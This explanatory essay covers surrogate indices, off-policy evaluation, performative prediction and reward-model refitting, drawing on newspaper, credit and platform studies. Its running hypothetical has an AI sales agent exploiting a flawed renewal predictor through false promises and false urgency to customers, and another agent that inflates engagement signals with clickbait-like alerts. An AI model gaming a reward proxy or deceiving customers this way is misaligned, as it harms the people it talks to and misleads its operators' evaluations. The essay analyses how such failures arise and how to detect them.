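After six months, the researchers knew how much each subscriber had paid so far and how many articles each had read in 20 sections of the website. Statisticians call early measurements that stand in for a later outcome *surrogates*. The researchers fitted a model on data from 2015 to 2018 to predict three-year revenue from these signals and from subscriber characteristics such as length of subscription. The prediction is called a *surrogate index*:

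surrogate index = average long-term revenue of past subscribers with the same characteristics and early signals.

They then looked for the policy with the highest average index. It gave the discount to 21% of subscribers. Compared with giving no discounts, its forecast gain over three years was $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total.

In the second experiment, this policy, with some added randomness, determined who got an offer, and a random draw determined which of the six offers they got. The researchers then trained a new policy on the results. It gave 27% of subscribers the $5.99 price for four weeks, 25% the same price for eight weeks, 25% only a thank-you email and 23% nothing. Each of the other offers went to less than 1%. The forecast gain was $30 per subscriber (interval $12 to $50), or $2.8 million in total. The study's headline gain of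 $4–5 million combines the two forecasts, so it is predicted rather than measured revenue.

### When optimizing the index optimizes revenue

The true value of an offer is a sum over all possible early signals. Each term multiplies the probability of the signals under that offer by the average revenue of subscribers who got the offer and showed those signals. The index replaces that average with the average for past subscribers who showed the same signals. Yang and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree for every policy under three assumptions:

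- **Randomization:** every subscriber has some chance of each action, and that chance depends only on recorded characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** among subscribers with the same characteristics and signals, those who got the offer bring the same revenue as those who didn't. This is plausible if the offer affects revenue only through the measured signals.
- **Comparability:** the same characteristics and signals lead to the same revenue in the experiment as in the past data.

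The researchers can guarantee only the first assumption, through how they assign offers. They cannot test surrogacy directly, and they describe comparability as a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true.

The newspaper can choose the right offer without predicting its exact effect. If a discount would raise revenue from a subscriber by $40 and the index forecasts a gain of $15, the subscriber still gets the discount. The newspaper loses money only when the index gets the sign wrong, for example by forecasting a gain of $5 when the true effect is a loss of $5. This is more likely when many subscribers have true effects close to zero.

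A company that simulates its customers needs a further assumption. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the simulated short-term responses must stand in for real ones, which must in turn stand in for the long-term outcome.

### An agent that can produce the signals

Suppose the only early signal is whether a subscriber reads at least ten articles a month. In the past, subscribers who did so brought in $600 over three years, and the rest brought in $300. With no offer, 40% of subscribers read that much. A discount encourages another 10% of subscribers to form a reading habit, and they pay as much as other regular readers. This example ignores the cost of the discount.

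Suppose the newspaper uses an agent that writes personalized alerts with enticing headlines. Another 40% of subscribers open ten articles a month, but they don't form a habit and still bring in $300.

| | No offer | Discount | Alerts from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reading ten articles a month | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average surrogate index | $420 | $450 | $540 |
| Average true revenue | $420 | $450 | $420 |

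The index is exactly right for past subscribers and for the discount, so a backtest would find no error. But an agent trained on it would choose the alerts, which add nothing to revenue. Surrogacy fails for the alerts because revenue depends on the action even when the signal is known. Regular readers bring in $600 on average without the alerts but only $450 with them.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. A platform finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends notifications every seven days. More users are then active on day 7, but activity that day no longer predicts activity on day 60.

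The newspaper could add a signal that records whether an alert prompted each visit. That would restore surrogacy but leave a coverage problem, because past subscribers never received such alerts and the index would have no data on how much prompted visits are worth. The sales company already has this problem. Its predictor takes the whole transcript as input, including the agent's false promise, but was trained on few such promises.

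In the first *Globe* experiment, the policy could only select who got one fixed discount, so it could not cause this failure by developing a new way to attract clicks.

### Three ways to value a policy from logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's true value from episodes that another policy produced. Suppose a newspaper gave a discount to a random 20% of subscribers. In a log of ten subscribers, the two with the discount brought in $500 and $300, and the other eight brought in $250 each. The newspaper wants to know what the average revenue per subscriber would be if it gave the discount to 60%.

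*Importance weighting* multiplies each logged revenue by its density ratio, w:

value = average of (w × revenue).

The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a subscriber with the discount and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for one without. The estimate is therefore (3 × 500 + 3 × 300 + 8 × 0.5 × 250)/10 = $340. This method needs no predictor and is right on average if the probabilities are correct, but it can be very noisy. If the subscriber who brought in $300 had brought in $500, the estimate would have risen by $60.

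The *direct method* uses a predictor instead of weights:

value = average predicted revenue under the new policy's actions.

Suppose the predictor forecasts $480 with the discount and $250 without it. The estimate is 0.6 × 480 + 0.4 × 250 = $388. The logged subscribers with the discount averaged only $400, but the method doesn't use that figure, so any error in the predictions carries over into the estimate. The rising reward curve during reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because the sales agent's predicted value of 0.82 is a direct-method estimate calculated on the agent's own conversations.

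The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and corrects it using the predictor's errors on the logs:

value = direct estimate + average of [w × (revenue − predicted revenue)].

The errors are $20 and −$180 for the two subscribers with the discount and zero for the others. The correction is 3 × (20 − 180)/10 = −$48, which lowers the estimate to $340. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the density ratios or the predictions are correct. Good predictions also reduce noise, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole revenues.

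The same correction would reveal the sales predictor's error. The overpromising pitch makes up 1% of the logs and has a ratio of 80, and the predictor scores it 0.7 too high, so the correction is −0.01 × 80 × 0.7 = −0.56. This lowers the estimate from 0.82 to the true value of 0.26 without data from new customers. The correction works because the example has only two kinds of conversation and the company knows how common each is under both policies.

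Yang and colleagues used the doubly robust estimator throughout. For their three-year forecasts, the real revenue didn't exist yet, so they used the surrogate index in its place in the formula. The correction therefore moved the estimate toward the index. Detecting a failure of surrogacy or comparability would require real revenue.

### What 18 months of revenue showed

By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment. They built a new index to predict 18-month revenue from the early months, learned a policy from it, and used the actual revenue in the doubly robust formula to estimate the policy's value.

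| What the policy maximized | Result, measured by 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Index based on the first month | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Index based on the first two to six months | Significant gain over giving no discounts |
| Revenue in the early months alone | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Index based on six months, compared with real 18-month revenue | $8 less per subscriber (interval from $24 less to $5 more) |

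One month was probably too short because the discount lasted eight weeks, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price. The gain also depended on choosing the right recipients. Among the subscribers who got the discount in the experiment, it reduced cancellations by an estimated 28%, but its average effect on revenue was still mostly negative after 18 months.

This is evidence that a policy optimized on predicted outcomes can raise true value. The evidence that it does as well as a policy optimized on the true outcomes is weaker. The researchers estimated the learned policy's value from a random fifth of the first experiment, rather than by testing it on its own group of subscribers for 18 months. That fifth would contain only about 160 subscribers with the discount. Sigerson and colleagues, who include Eckles, say the comparison between the two policies has low statistical power.

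The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers, only slightly more than expected by chance. Two unrelated policies that each gave the discount to 21% of subscribers, the share under the three-year policy, would agree on 0.21² + 0.79² = 67%.

The relationship between offers and outcomes also seemed to have changed. The $4.99 offer was in both experiments, but its effects in the first and sixth months differed between them. The researchers therefore used only the second experiment's data to learn the new policy. Subscribers also got the discount automatically in the first experiment but had to click a button to get it in the second.

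### Why the logs run out for long agent runs

The newspaper makes one choice per subscriber, so each weight is a single ratio, but some weights are still large. If a subscriber had a 1% chance of getting the discount and got it, that subscriber counts 100 times in the estimate for a policy that would always give the discount.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. It is roughly the number of on-policy episodes that would give an equally precise estimate:

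effective sample size = number of logged episodes / average of w².

In the sales example, the average of w² is 64, so 10,000 logged conversations have an effective sample size of about 156, which is enough to detect a large fall in renewals.

The weight w of a 100-step run is the product of 100 ratios, one for each step. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the ratios are independent, the average of w² is the product of the average squared ratios for each step. An average squared ratio (the second moment) of 1.1 per step would result from a modest change in policy. For example, the old policy might choose between two options equally often, and the new one might choose one of them 66% of the time.

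| Steps per run | Average of w² | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9,091 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3,855 |
| 50 | 117 | 85 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.73 |

At 100 steps, the whole archive gives only as much precision as 0.73 runs of the new policy. Matching the precision of 100 new runs would take about 1.4 million logged runs. In the two-option example, a typical logged run has a weight of about 0.005, while fewer than one run in 1,000 account for about half of the total weight. A sample size calculated from the archive's own weights can be much larger than 0.73, because the runs with the largest weights are usually missing from the archive.

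For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) can count as a step, so 100 steps is short. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the ratios for single tokens while a small model trained on outputs from older versions of itself. By training step 11, the effective sample size had fallen below half the batch, which corresponds to a second moment above 2 per token. With ten independent tokens at that level, 10,000 samples would have an effective size of less than ten.

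Developers often cap large weights to reduce noise, but *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that this introduces bias. The bias can hide the behavior that training has made more common. If the sales company capped its weights at 10, the doubly robust correction would shrink from −0.56 to −0.07, and the estimate would be 0.75 instead of 0.26. With long runs, evaluators must choose between an estimate that is mostly noise and one that relies mostly on the predictor. A randomized trial needs no such weights, but it takes the full 90 days.

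### Running the new policy for a short time

Surrogacy is harder to defend when an agent continues to act after the early signals. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two policies that no early measurement can distinguish, because they behave identically until the last step, when one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing.

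They instead run the new policy for a short time and predict the rest from historical data. They assume that, after the same early history, the old and new policies have the same expected later outcome. This assumption is weaker than ordinary surrogacy, which requires the same of every possible policy. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, observing the first 10% of each run was enough to tell whether the new policy would outperform the old one, even where the assumption didn't strictly hold.

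The early histories still have to resemble past ones. In *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) prove an error bound that grows with the largest density ratio between new and old histories. Their method can handle actions that never appeared in the logs, but only if those actions lead to situations similar to those in the logs.

Spotify has tested a related system, described in *Impatient Bandits*, on real users. It predicts how many days a user will listen to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it, and updates its estimates as each day's listening data arrives. Unlike Yang and colleagues' method, it treats the early signals as imperfect and tracks the remaining uncertainty. The live test compared it with a system that learned only from completed 60-day records.

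For recently released podcasts, the new system raised the number of listening days per recommendation shown by more than 50%. Across all podcasts the gain was 7%, despite slightly fewer initial discoveries. Both figures are based on observed 60-day outcomes. As at the newspaper, the policy chose among existing options, so it could not change a podcast to make people return in the first week.

Wider industry experience also suggests that early results usually agree with later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. They also describe exceptions, such as when Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

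Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so most of the evidence from long experiments concerns modest changes. Reinforcement learning may push the early signals far beyond that range.

### Pinterest's rewards for longer-term use

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has built signals of long-term use into the models that rank its images. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues first looked for behavior that preceded a lasting increase in activity (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). They studied users who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became active at least three days a week for the next two weeks. A model predicted which users would do so with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70.

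Under one way of scaling the data, users who clicked on more images were more likely to return. The relationship reversed when the researchers measured clicks per image shown and compared that rate with each user's usual rate. Saving images predicted that users would return under both methods.

The researchers used these findings to design three rewards. The first credits an image for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. The second penalizes images that users open and close almost immediately without doing anything else. The third credits images that engage a user in a new interest. In live tests of about a month each on the home page, all three increased use among regular (core) users and others.

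| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for very short views | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The reward for deeper sessions also worked elsewhere on the platform. It raised successful sessions by 0.15% for related images and 0.14% for notifications, and raised the share of searches that led to a meaningful action by 0.25%.

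A session counts as successful if the user saves, downloads or opens an image, among other actions, so this measure overlaps with the behavior the models reward. Weekly active users, a more independent check, rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session reward on the home page and by 0.11% with the same kind of reward for notifications. These increases show only that people kept returning over a few weeks.

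The first version of the penalty for short views applied to views of less than one second for all users. Overall home-page figures improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less regular users and that the home page was drawing activity away from other parts of the platform. The researchers found that a half-second threshold suited the less regular users better. In a month-long test of the revised penalty, total time spent rose by 0.35%, and daily and weekly active users trended upward in both groups.

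## Loan applicants who adapt to a credit score

At the *Boston Globe*, the same discount had different effects in 2018 and 2019. A predictor can also cause such a change, because people respond to decisions based on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study what happens when a developer refits the predictor on data from people who have responded this way. Their main example is a simulated lender.

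### A lender that keeps refitting its model

The simulation starts from 18,357 credit records, of which 45% ended in default. The lender fits a logistic regression that predicts default from ten features. Applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. Each round has three steps:

1. The lender puts a model with weights θ into use.
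2. Each applicant changes the three features to lower the predicted risk, at a cost that grows with the square of the change.
3. The lender refits the model on the changed features and the applicants' real defaults.

With these costs, the best response is to lower each feature by ε × θ, where ε measures how easily applicants can change their features. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 and ε is 0.1, every applicant lowers it by 0.05 standard deviations.

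The changes applicants make lead the model to rate them as safer but don't affect whether they default. If adapting lowered everyone's predicted log-odds of default by 1, an applicant whose predicted chance of default was 50% would now get 27%, while the real chance stayed at 50%. When the lender refits the model to correct this, applicants adapt to the new weights, and the new model may be wrong too.

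The weights settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when it was large. A backtest on the original records would give the same result for every ε, because nobody had adapted yet. The records are real, but the researchers assumed the formula for how applicants respond, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real applicants adapt.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues describe the response with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which is the distribution of data that appears when model θ is in use. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on its own data:

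performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ).

An *optimal* predictor has the lowest possible performative risk. A *stable* predictor is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it, so refitting on that data returns the same predictor.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. A coin has a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The predictor forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the forecast influences the coin:

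chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A predictor fitted before any forecasts were in use has θ = 0.2, so it forecasts a 70% chance of heads for a coin with X = +1. Using that forecast raises the real chance to 74%. Refitting repeatedly gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and matches the real chance of heads.

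The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. A predictor with this value forecasts 83% for a coin that lands heads 77% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable predictor. The exaggerated forecast lowers the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The stable predictor would do better on a calibration check, even though its error is higher.

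Both definitions are about prediction error, but the sales company wants renewals. A predictor that drove every customer away and forecast this correctly would have zero performative risk.

### When refitting settles

Refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictor, compared with how firmly the data determine the best fit. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/s.

The sensitivity ε is how far the data distribution can move when the weights change by one unit. The smoothness s limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data or weights change. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most ρ = εs/γ. If ρ is 0.5, five refits remove at least about 97% of the distance.

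The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In a variant of the credit simulation, the lender took one small step toward the best fit each round instead of refitting fully. The weights still settled for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the corresponding condition.

When the condition fails, a stable predictor may not exist, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which refitting never settles. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so refitting on the latest outcome alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. Outcomes jump similarly when people act on a threshold, as when a school offers extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

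*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition by letting the developer choose at random among several predictors. The predictors come from a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single predictor in hindsight. A random mixture of these predictors becomes stable no matter how people respond.

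In the alternating example, one such method is to refit on all outcomes so far, not just the latest. Starting from a forecast of 1, the next forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. Stability ends the cycle, and no fixed forecast would do much better on the resulting outcomes, but a forecast near 50% gives almost no information about them.

The guarantee can require many deployments. For a general convex loss, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments, so reducing it to 0.01 takes around 10,000. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, reduces the number to about d × ln(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The paper also proves that, at high accuracy,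 no method can do much better in the worst case.

If each deployment had to wait 90 days for outcomes, 46 deployments would take more than 11 years. The theorems also assume that the loss is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks, and a reward model can have billions of parameters.

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that regularization can make repeated refitting converge even when the feedback is strong. In his model, the average outcome is a stable part plus b times the prediction. If b is 1.5, each refit multiplies any deviation by 1.5, so the predictions diverge. Penalizing large predictions with strength δ changes the factor to b/(1 + δ), which is 0.75 when δ is 1. The predictions then converge to a multiple of the stable part, but are only half as large as the actual outcomes. If used as a reward, they would correctly rank episodes by the stable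 part, but their halved spread would have the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

### A policy as a very responsive applicant

Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, because the policy determines which situations and actions appear in the data. A policy trained against an outcome predictor resembles a loan applicant who searches through every possible application for the one with the best score.

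A small change in scores can greatly change how such an applicant behaves. Suppose two sales pitches score 0.50 and 0.51. Without a penalty, the best policy always uses the second. If a refit lowers that pitch's score by 0.02, to 0.49, the best policy always uses the first.

A KL penalty limits this reaction. The bound below follows from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, which multiplies each episode's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. These papers do not report this bound.

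Suppose a refit changes each score by at most Δ, up or down. The ratio between the probabilities of any two episodes then changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β), and so do the odds of any kind of episode. A change in odds of that size moves a share the most when it takes the share from just below 50% to just above it, which gives

change in share ≤ tanh(Δ/(2β)) ≤ Δ/(2β).

The limit on this movement is therefore roughly proportional to the score change divided by β. If a refit changes scores by up to 0.01, any pitch's share can change by at most 7.5 percentage points when β is 0.067, and by at most 1.25 points when β is 0.4. Training may stop short of the exact optimum or end up elsewhere, so the bound is only a guide to how far real agents move.

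### When customers respond too

The bound limits how far the policy moves after a refit. Whether the whole loop settles also depends on how much that movement changes the next refit.

Suppose the sales agent can tell customers that an offer ends tonight. When this urgent pitch is very rare, 70% of the customers who hear it renew. Each rise of ten percentage points in its share of conversations lowers that rate by four percentage points, because customers talk to each other and stop believing it. In ordinary conversations, 50% of customers renew. The starting policy uses the urgent pitch in 10% of conversations. In each round, the company refits the predictor perfectly to the latest outcomes, then retrains the agent from the starting policy to the KL-penalized optimum.

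| Round | Share of urgent pitch, β = 0.2 | Share of urgent pitch, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 73% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% |
| 3 | 18% | 84% |
| 4 | 17% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 85% |

With the stronger penalty, the share settles at about 17.5%, and 52.3% of all customers renew. With the weaker penalty, the agent alternates between overusing the pitch and almost abandoning it, and the overall renewal rate moves between about 38% and 50%. The predictor's backtest on the latest data is perfect in every round of both columns.

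The bound explains the difference. Only the urgent pitch's score changes here, which halves the limit to Δ/(4β). When the share changes by 0.1, the score changes by 0.04, so each round multiplies a deviation by at most 0.4/(4β) = 0.1/β. This maximum is 0.5 when β is 0.2, which guarantees that the share settles, and 2 when β is 0.05, which does not guarantee it.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) develops the general theory for environments whose rewards and probabilities of moving between situations can change in response to the policy. A stable policy earns at least as much as any other policy would in the environment that results from its use, while an optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that results from its own use.

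In the urgent-pitch example, the only stable policy without a penalty uses the pitch half the time. At that rate, the pitch works no better than an ordinary conversation, so the company gains nothing from it. Using it 25% of the time would be best, and 52.5% of customers would then renew. Mandal and colleagues give a similar example with two actions, in which the optimal policy takes the worse action a quarter of the time because doing so raises the reward for the other.

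They prove that repeated retraining converges if a quadratic penalty is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity. The required penalty can be impractically large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and no change in the transitions, their formula requires a penalty weight above 75,000. If each step's reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would overwhelm the reward. As with the credit model, milder penalties may still work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

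They also point out that a developer can observe the changed environment only in episodes the current policy produces. When the urgent pitch falls to 1% of conversations, the company gets little new evidence about whether customers have started to believe it again.

### Old conversations and changed customers

Training changes which conversations take place, and customers who come to distrust the agent may also respond differently to the same conversation. Reweighting old records can correct only for the first change. Ackermann and colleagues weight each old example by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy, refit the reward model, and repeat this after every few policy updates. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, a company can't calculate the starting policy's probability for conversations written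 by its staff, and the method requires it.

Reweighting does not correct for distrust. If half of last year's customers renewed after an ordinary conversation, but distrust means only 40% of current customers would, giving last year's records 80 times the weight still produces an average of 50%. In Hardt's analysis, the best prediction for an input changes when the response to that input changes, but not when the input only becomes more or less common. Reweighting therefore matters most for a predictor that is too simple, or has too little data, to be right about every input.

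In the credit simulation, the response changes even though only the applicants' features move. Someone who now reports two open credit lines might once have reported three, so an application that reports two carries a higher risk than before.

Recording more information sometimes helps. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of a bank's model. A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the bank might correct for this by including the rate as an input. Applicants may also change their payment habits to get a better score, which is harder to correct for. Similarly, the sales predictor can account for a discount mentioned in the transcript, but not for a warning the customer read elsewhere.

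The company could find out whether the response has changed by keeping a small random group of customers on the original agent. If their renewal rate fell from 50% to 40%, about 200 customers would usually be enough to detect it. The test wouldn't show whether the new agent had caused the fall, since a recession could have the same effect.

### Refitting the predictor during training

Collecting new outcomes under the current policy addresses both kinds of change, at least until the policy or the customers change again. Experiments with gold reward models show how much this can help when labels arrive immediately.

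Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, refitting and training. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model labelled them. The gap between predicted and gold scores shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

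The best method kept the labels from every round and restarted the policy from its original version each time. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Keeping every label worked well partly because the gold model stayed fixed. If customers had changed, the older labels would have biased the predictor toward their former behavior.

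More frequent refitting can help further. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on choices simulated by a larger reward model. They compared fitting a separate reward model once, refitting it after every 400 batches of 64 choices, and updating it after every batch. Both repeated schedules did much better than the single fit. The best version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a single fit with 200,000.

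That version also chose pairs of responses about which the reward model was uncertain, so the gain didn't come from updating alone. With updates after every batch, performance collapsed after a while until the researchers added a small positive constant to each training signal. The method also depends on fast labels. Collecting 20,000 choices takes about 312 batches, and waiting 90 days after each batch would take 77 years.

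Other methods use a program to check the policy's answers to problems, then update the reward model on the results. Easy problems produce few wrong answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a correction that gives rarer outcomes more weight. If 90% of the answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong answer gets 0.9.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model without any new ground truth. The reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and at each step it is trained to prefer the response it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Its agreement with held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4–78.6%, and the trained policy's win rate on summaries rose from about 75% to 81–82%.

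In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare each response's score with the score expected for its prompt and discard unclear cases. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, but to 76.5% when the policy stayed fixed. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses instead brought almost no gain.

These methods can extract more from what a reward model has already learned, but they can't supply evidence that customers have changed. They may also reinforce an existing mistake. A sales predictor that scores the overpromising pitch at 0.9 would label that pitch the winner, and training on that label would strengthen the preference.

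### Labels from 13 versions ago

Suppose the sales company releases a new version of its agent every week and refits the predictor on real renewals. Because 90 days is about 13 weeks, the newest labels always come from conversations with a version about 13 releases old.

The policy can change a lot in that time. If the odds of using the overpromising pitch grow by 20% a week, its share of conversations rises from 1% to almost 10% over 13 releases. If the odds double every week, it reaches 99%. In both cases, the newest labels come from an agent that used the pitch in 1% of conversations.

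Delay can also make corrections unstable. Suppose the agent overuses the urgent pitch, and each weekly update subtracts a fixed multiple of the excess visible in the newest labels. If labels arrived immediately, the excess would shrink for any multiple below 2, although multiples above 1 would overshoot. With labels 13 versions old, the limit falls to 0.12, by a standard calculation for delayed feedback. Above that, the swings grow because the company keeps correcting an excess for about three months after it has disappeared.

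Releasing less often makes the labels fewer versions old.

| Time between releases | Age of newest labels, in versions | Releases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 365 |
| 1 week | 13 | 52 |
| 30 days | 3 | 12 |
| 90 days | 1 | 4 |

Releasing less often helps only if the policy also changes less. A quarterly release that changes the agent as much as 13 weekly ones leaves the labels just as unrepresentative. The company could instead limit the change directly, for example by preventing any kind of conversation from becoming more than twice as common within 90 days. With weekly releases, that means growth of at most 5.5% a week.

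The limit slows good changes as much as bad ones. An excellent pitch that starts at 1% of conversations would need six doublings to reach 64%, which would take 540 days. During that time, most customers would still get the weaker pitch.

A tighter KL penalty has a similar drawback, because it guards against predictor errors but also limits the gain when the predictor is right. Suppose the predictor correctly favors a rare pitch that appears in 1% of conversations and leads to renewal 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. With β at 0.067, training raises the pitch's share to 80% and the overall renewal rate to 82%. With β at 0.4, the share reaches only 2.7% and the renewal rate 51.1%, so the company loses almost the entire gain.

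The penalty's effect also depends on which policy the distance is measured from. Penalizing distance from the starting policy limits the total movement. Asghari and colleagues instead penalize distance from a moving average of recent versions, which slows each change but allows the policy to drift any distance over time. The predictor can follow that drift if labels arrive immediately, but with a 90-day delay, the policy can move far from the newest labelled conversations in a series of small steps.

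Under Hardt's model, the company may be able to shorten the wait. If the feedback has constant strength, each refit changes the prediction by a fixed multiple of the previous change, so the company can calculate the final value from two refits. Suppose the forecast for one kind of conversation falls from 0.50 to 0.44 and then to 0.41. The second change is half the first, so further refits would approach 0.38, and the company could use that value after 180 days. This shortcut fails if customers' behavior is also drifting for other reasons, because the ratio of the two changes then reflects both the feedback and the drift.
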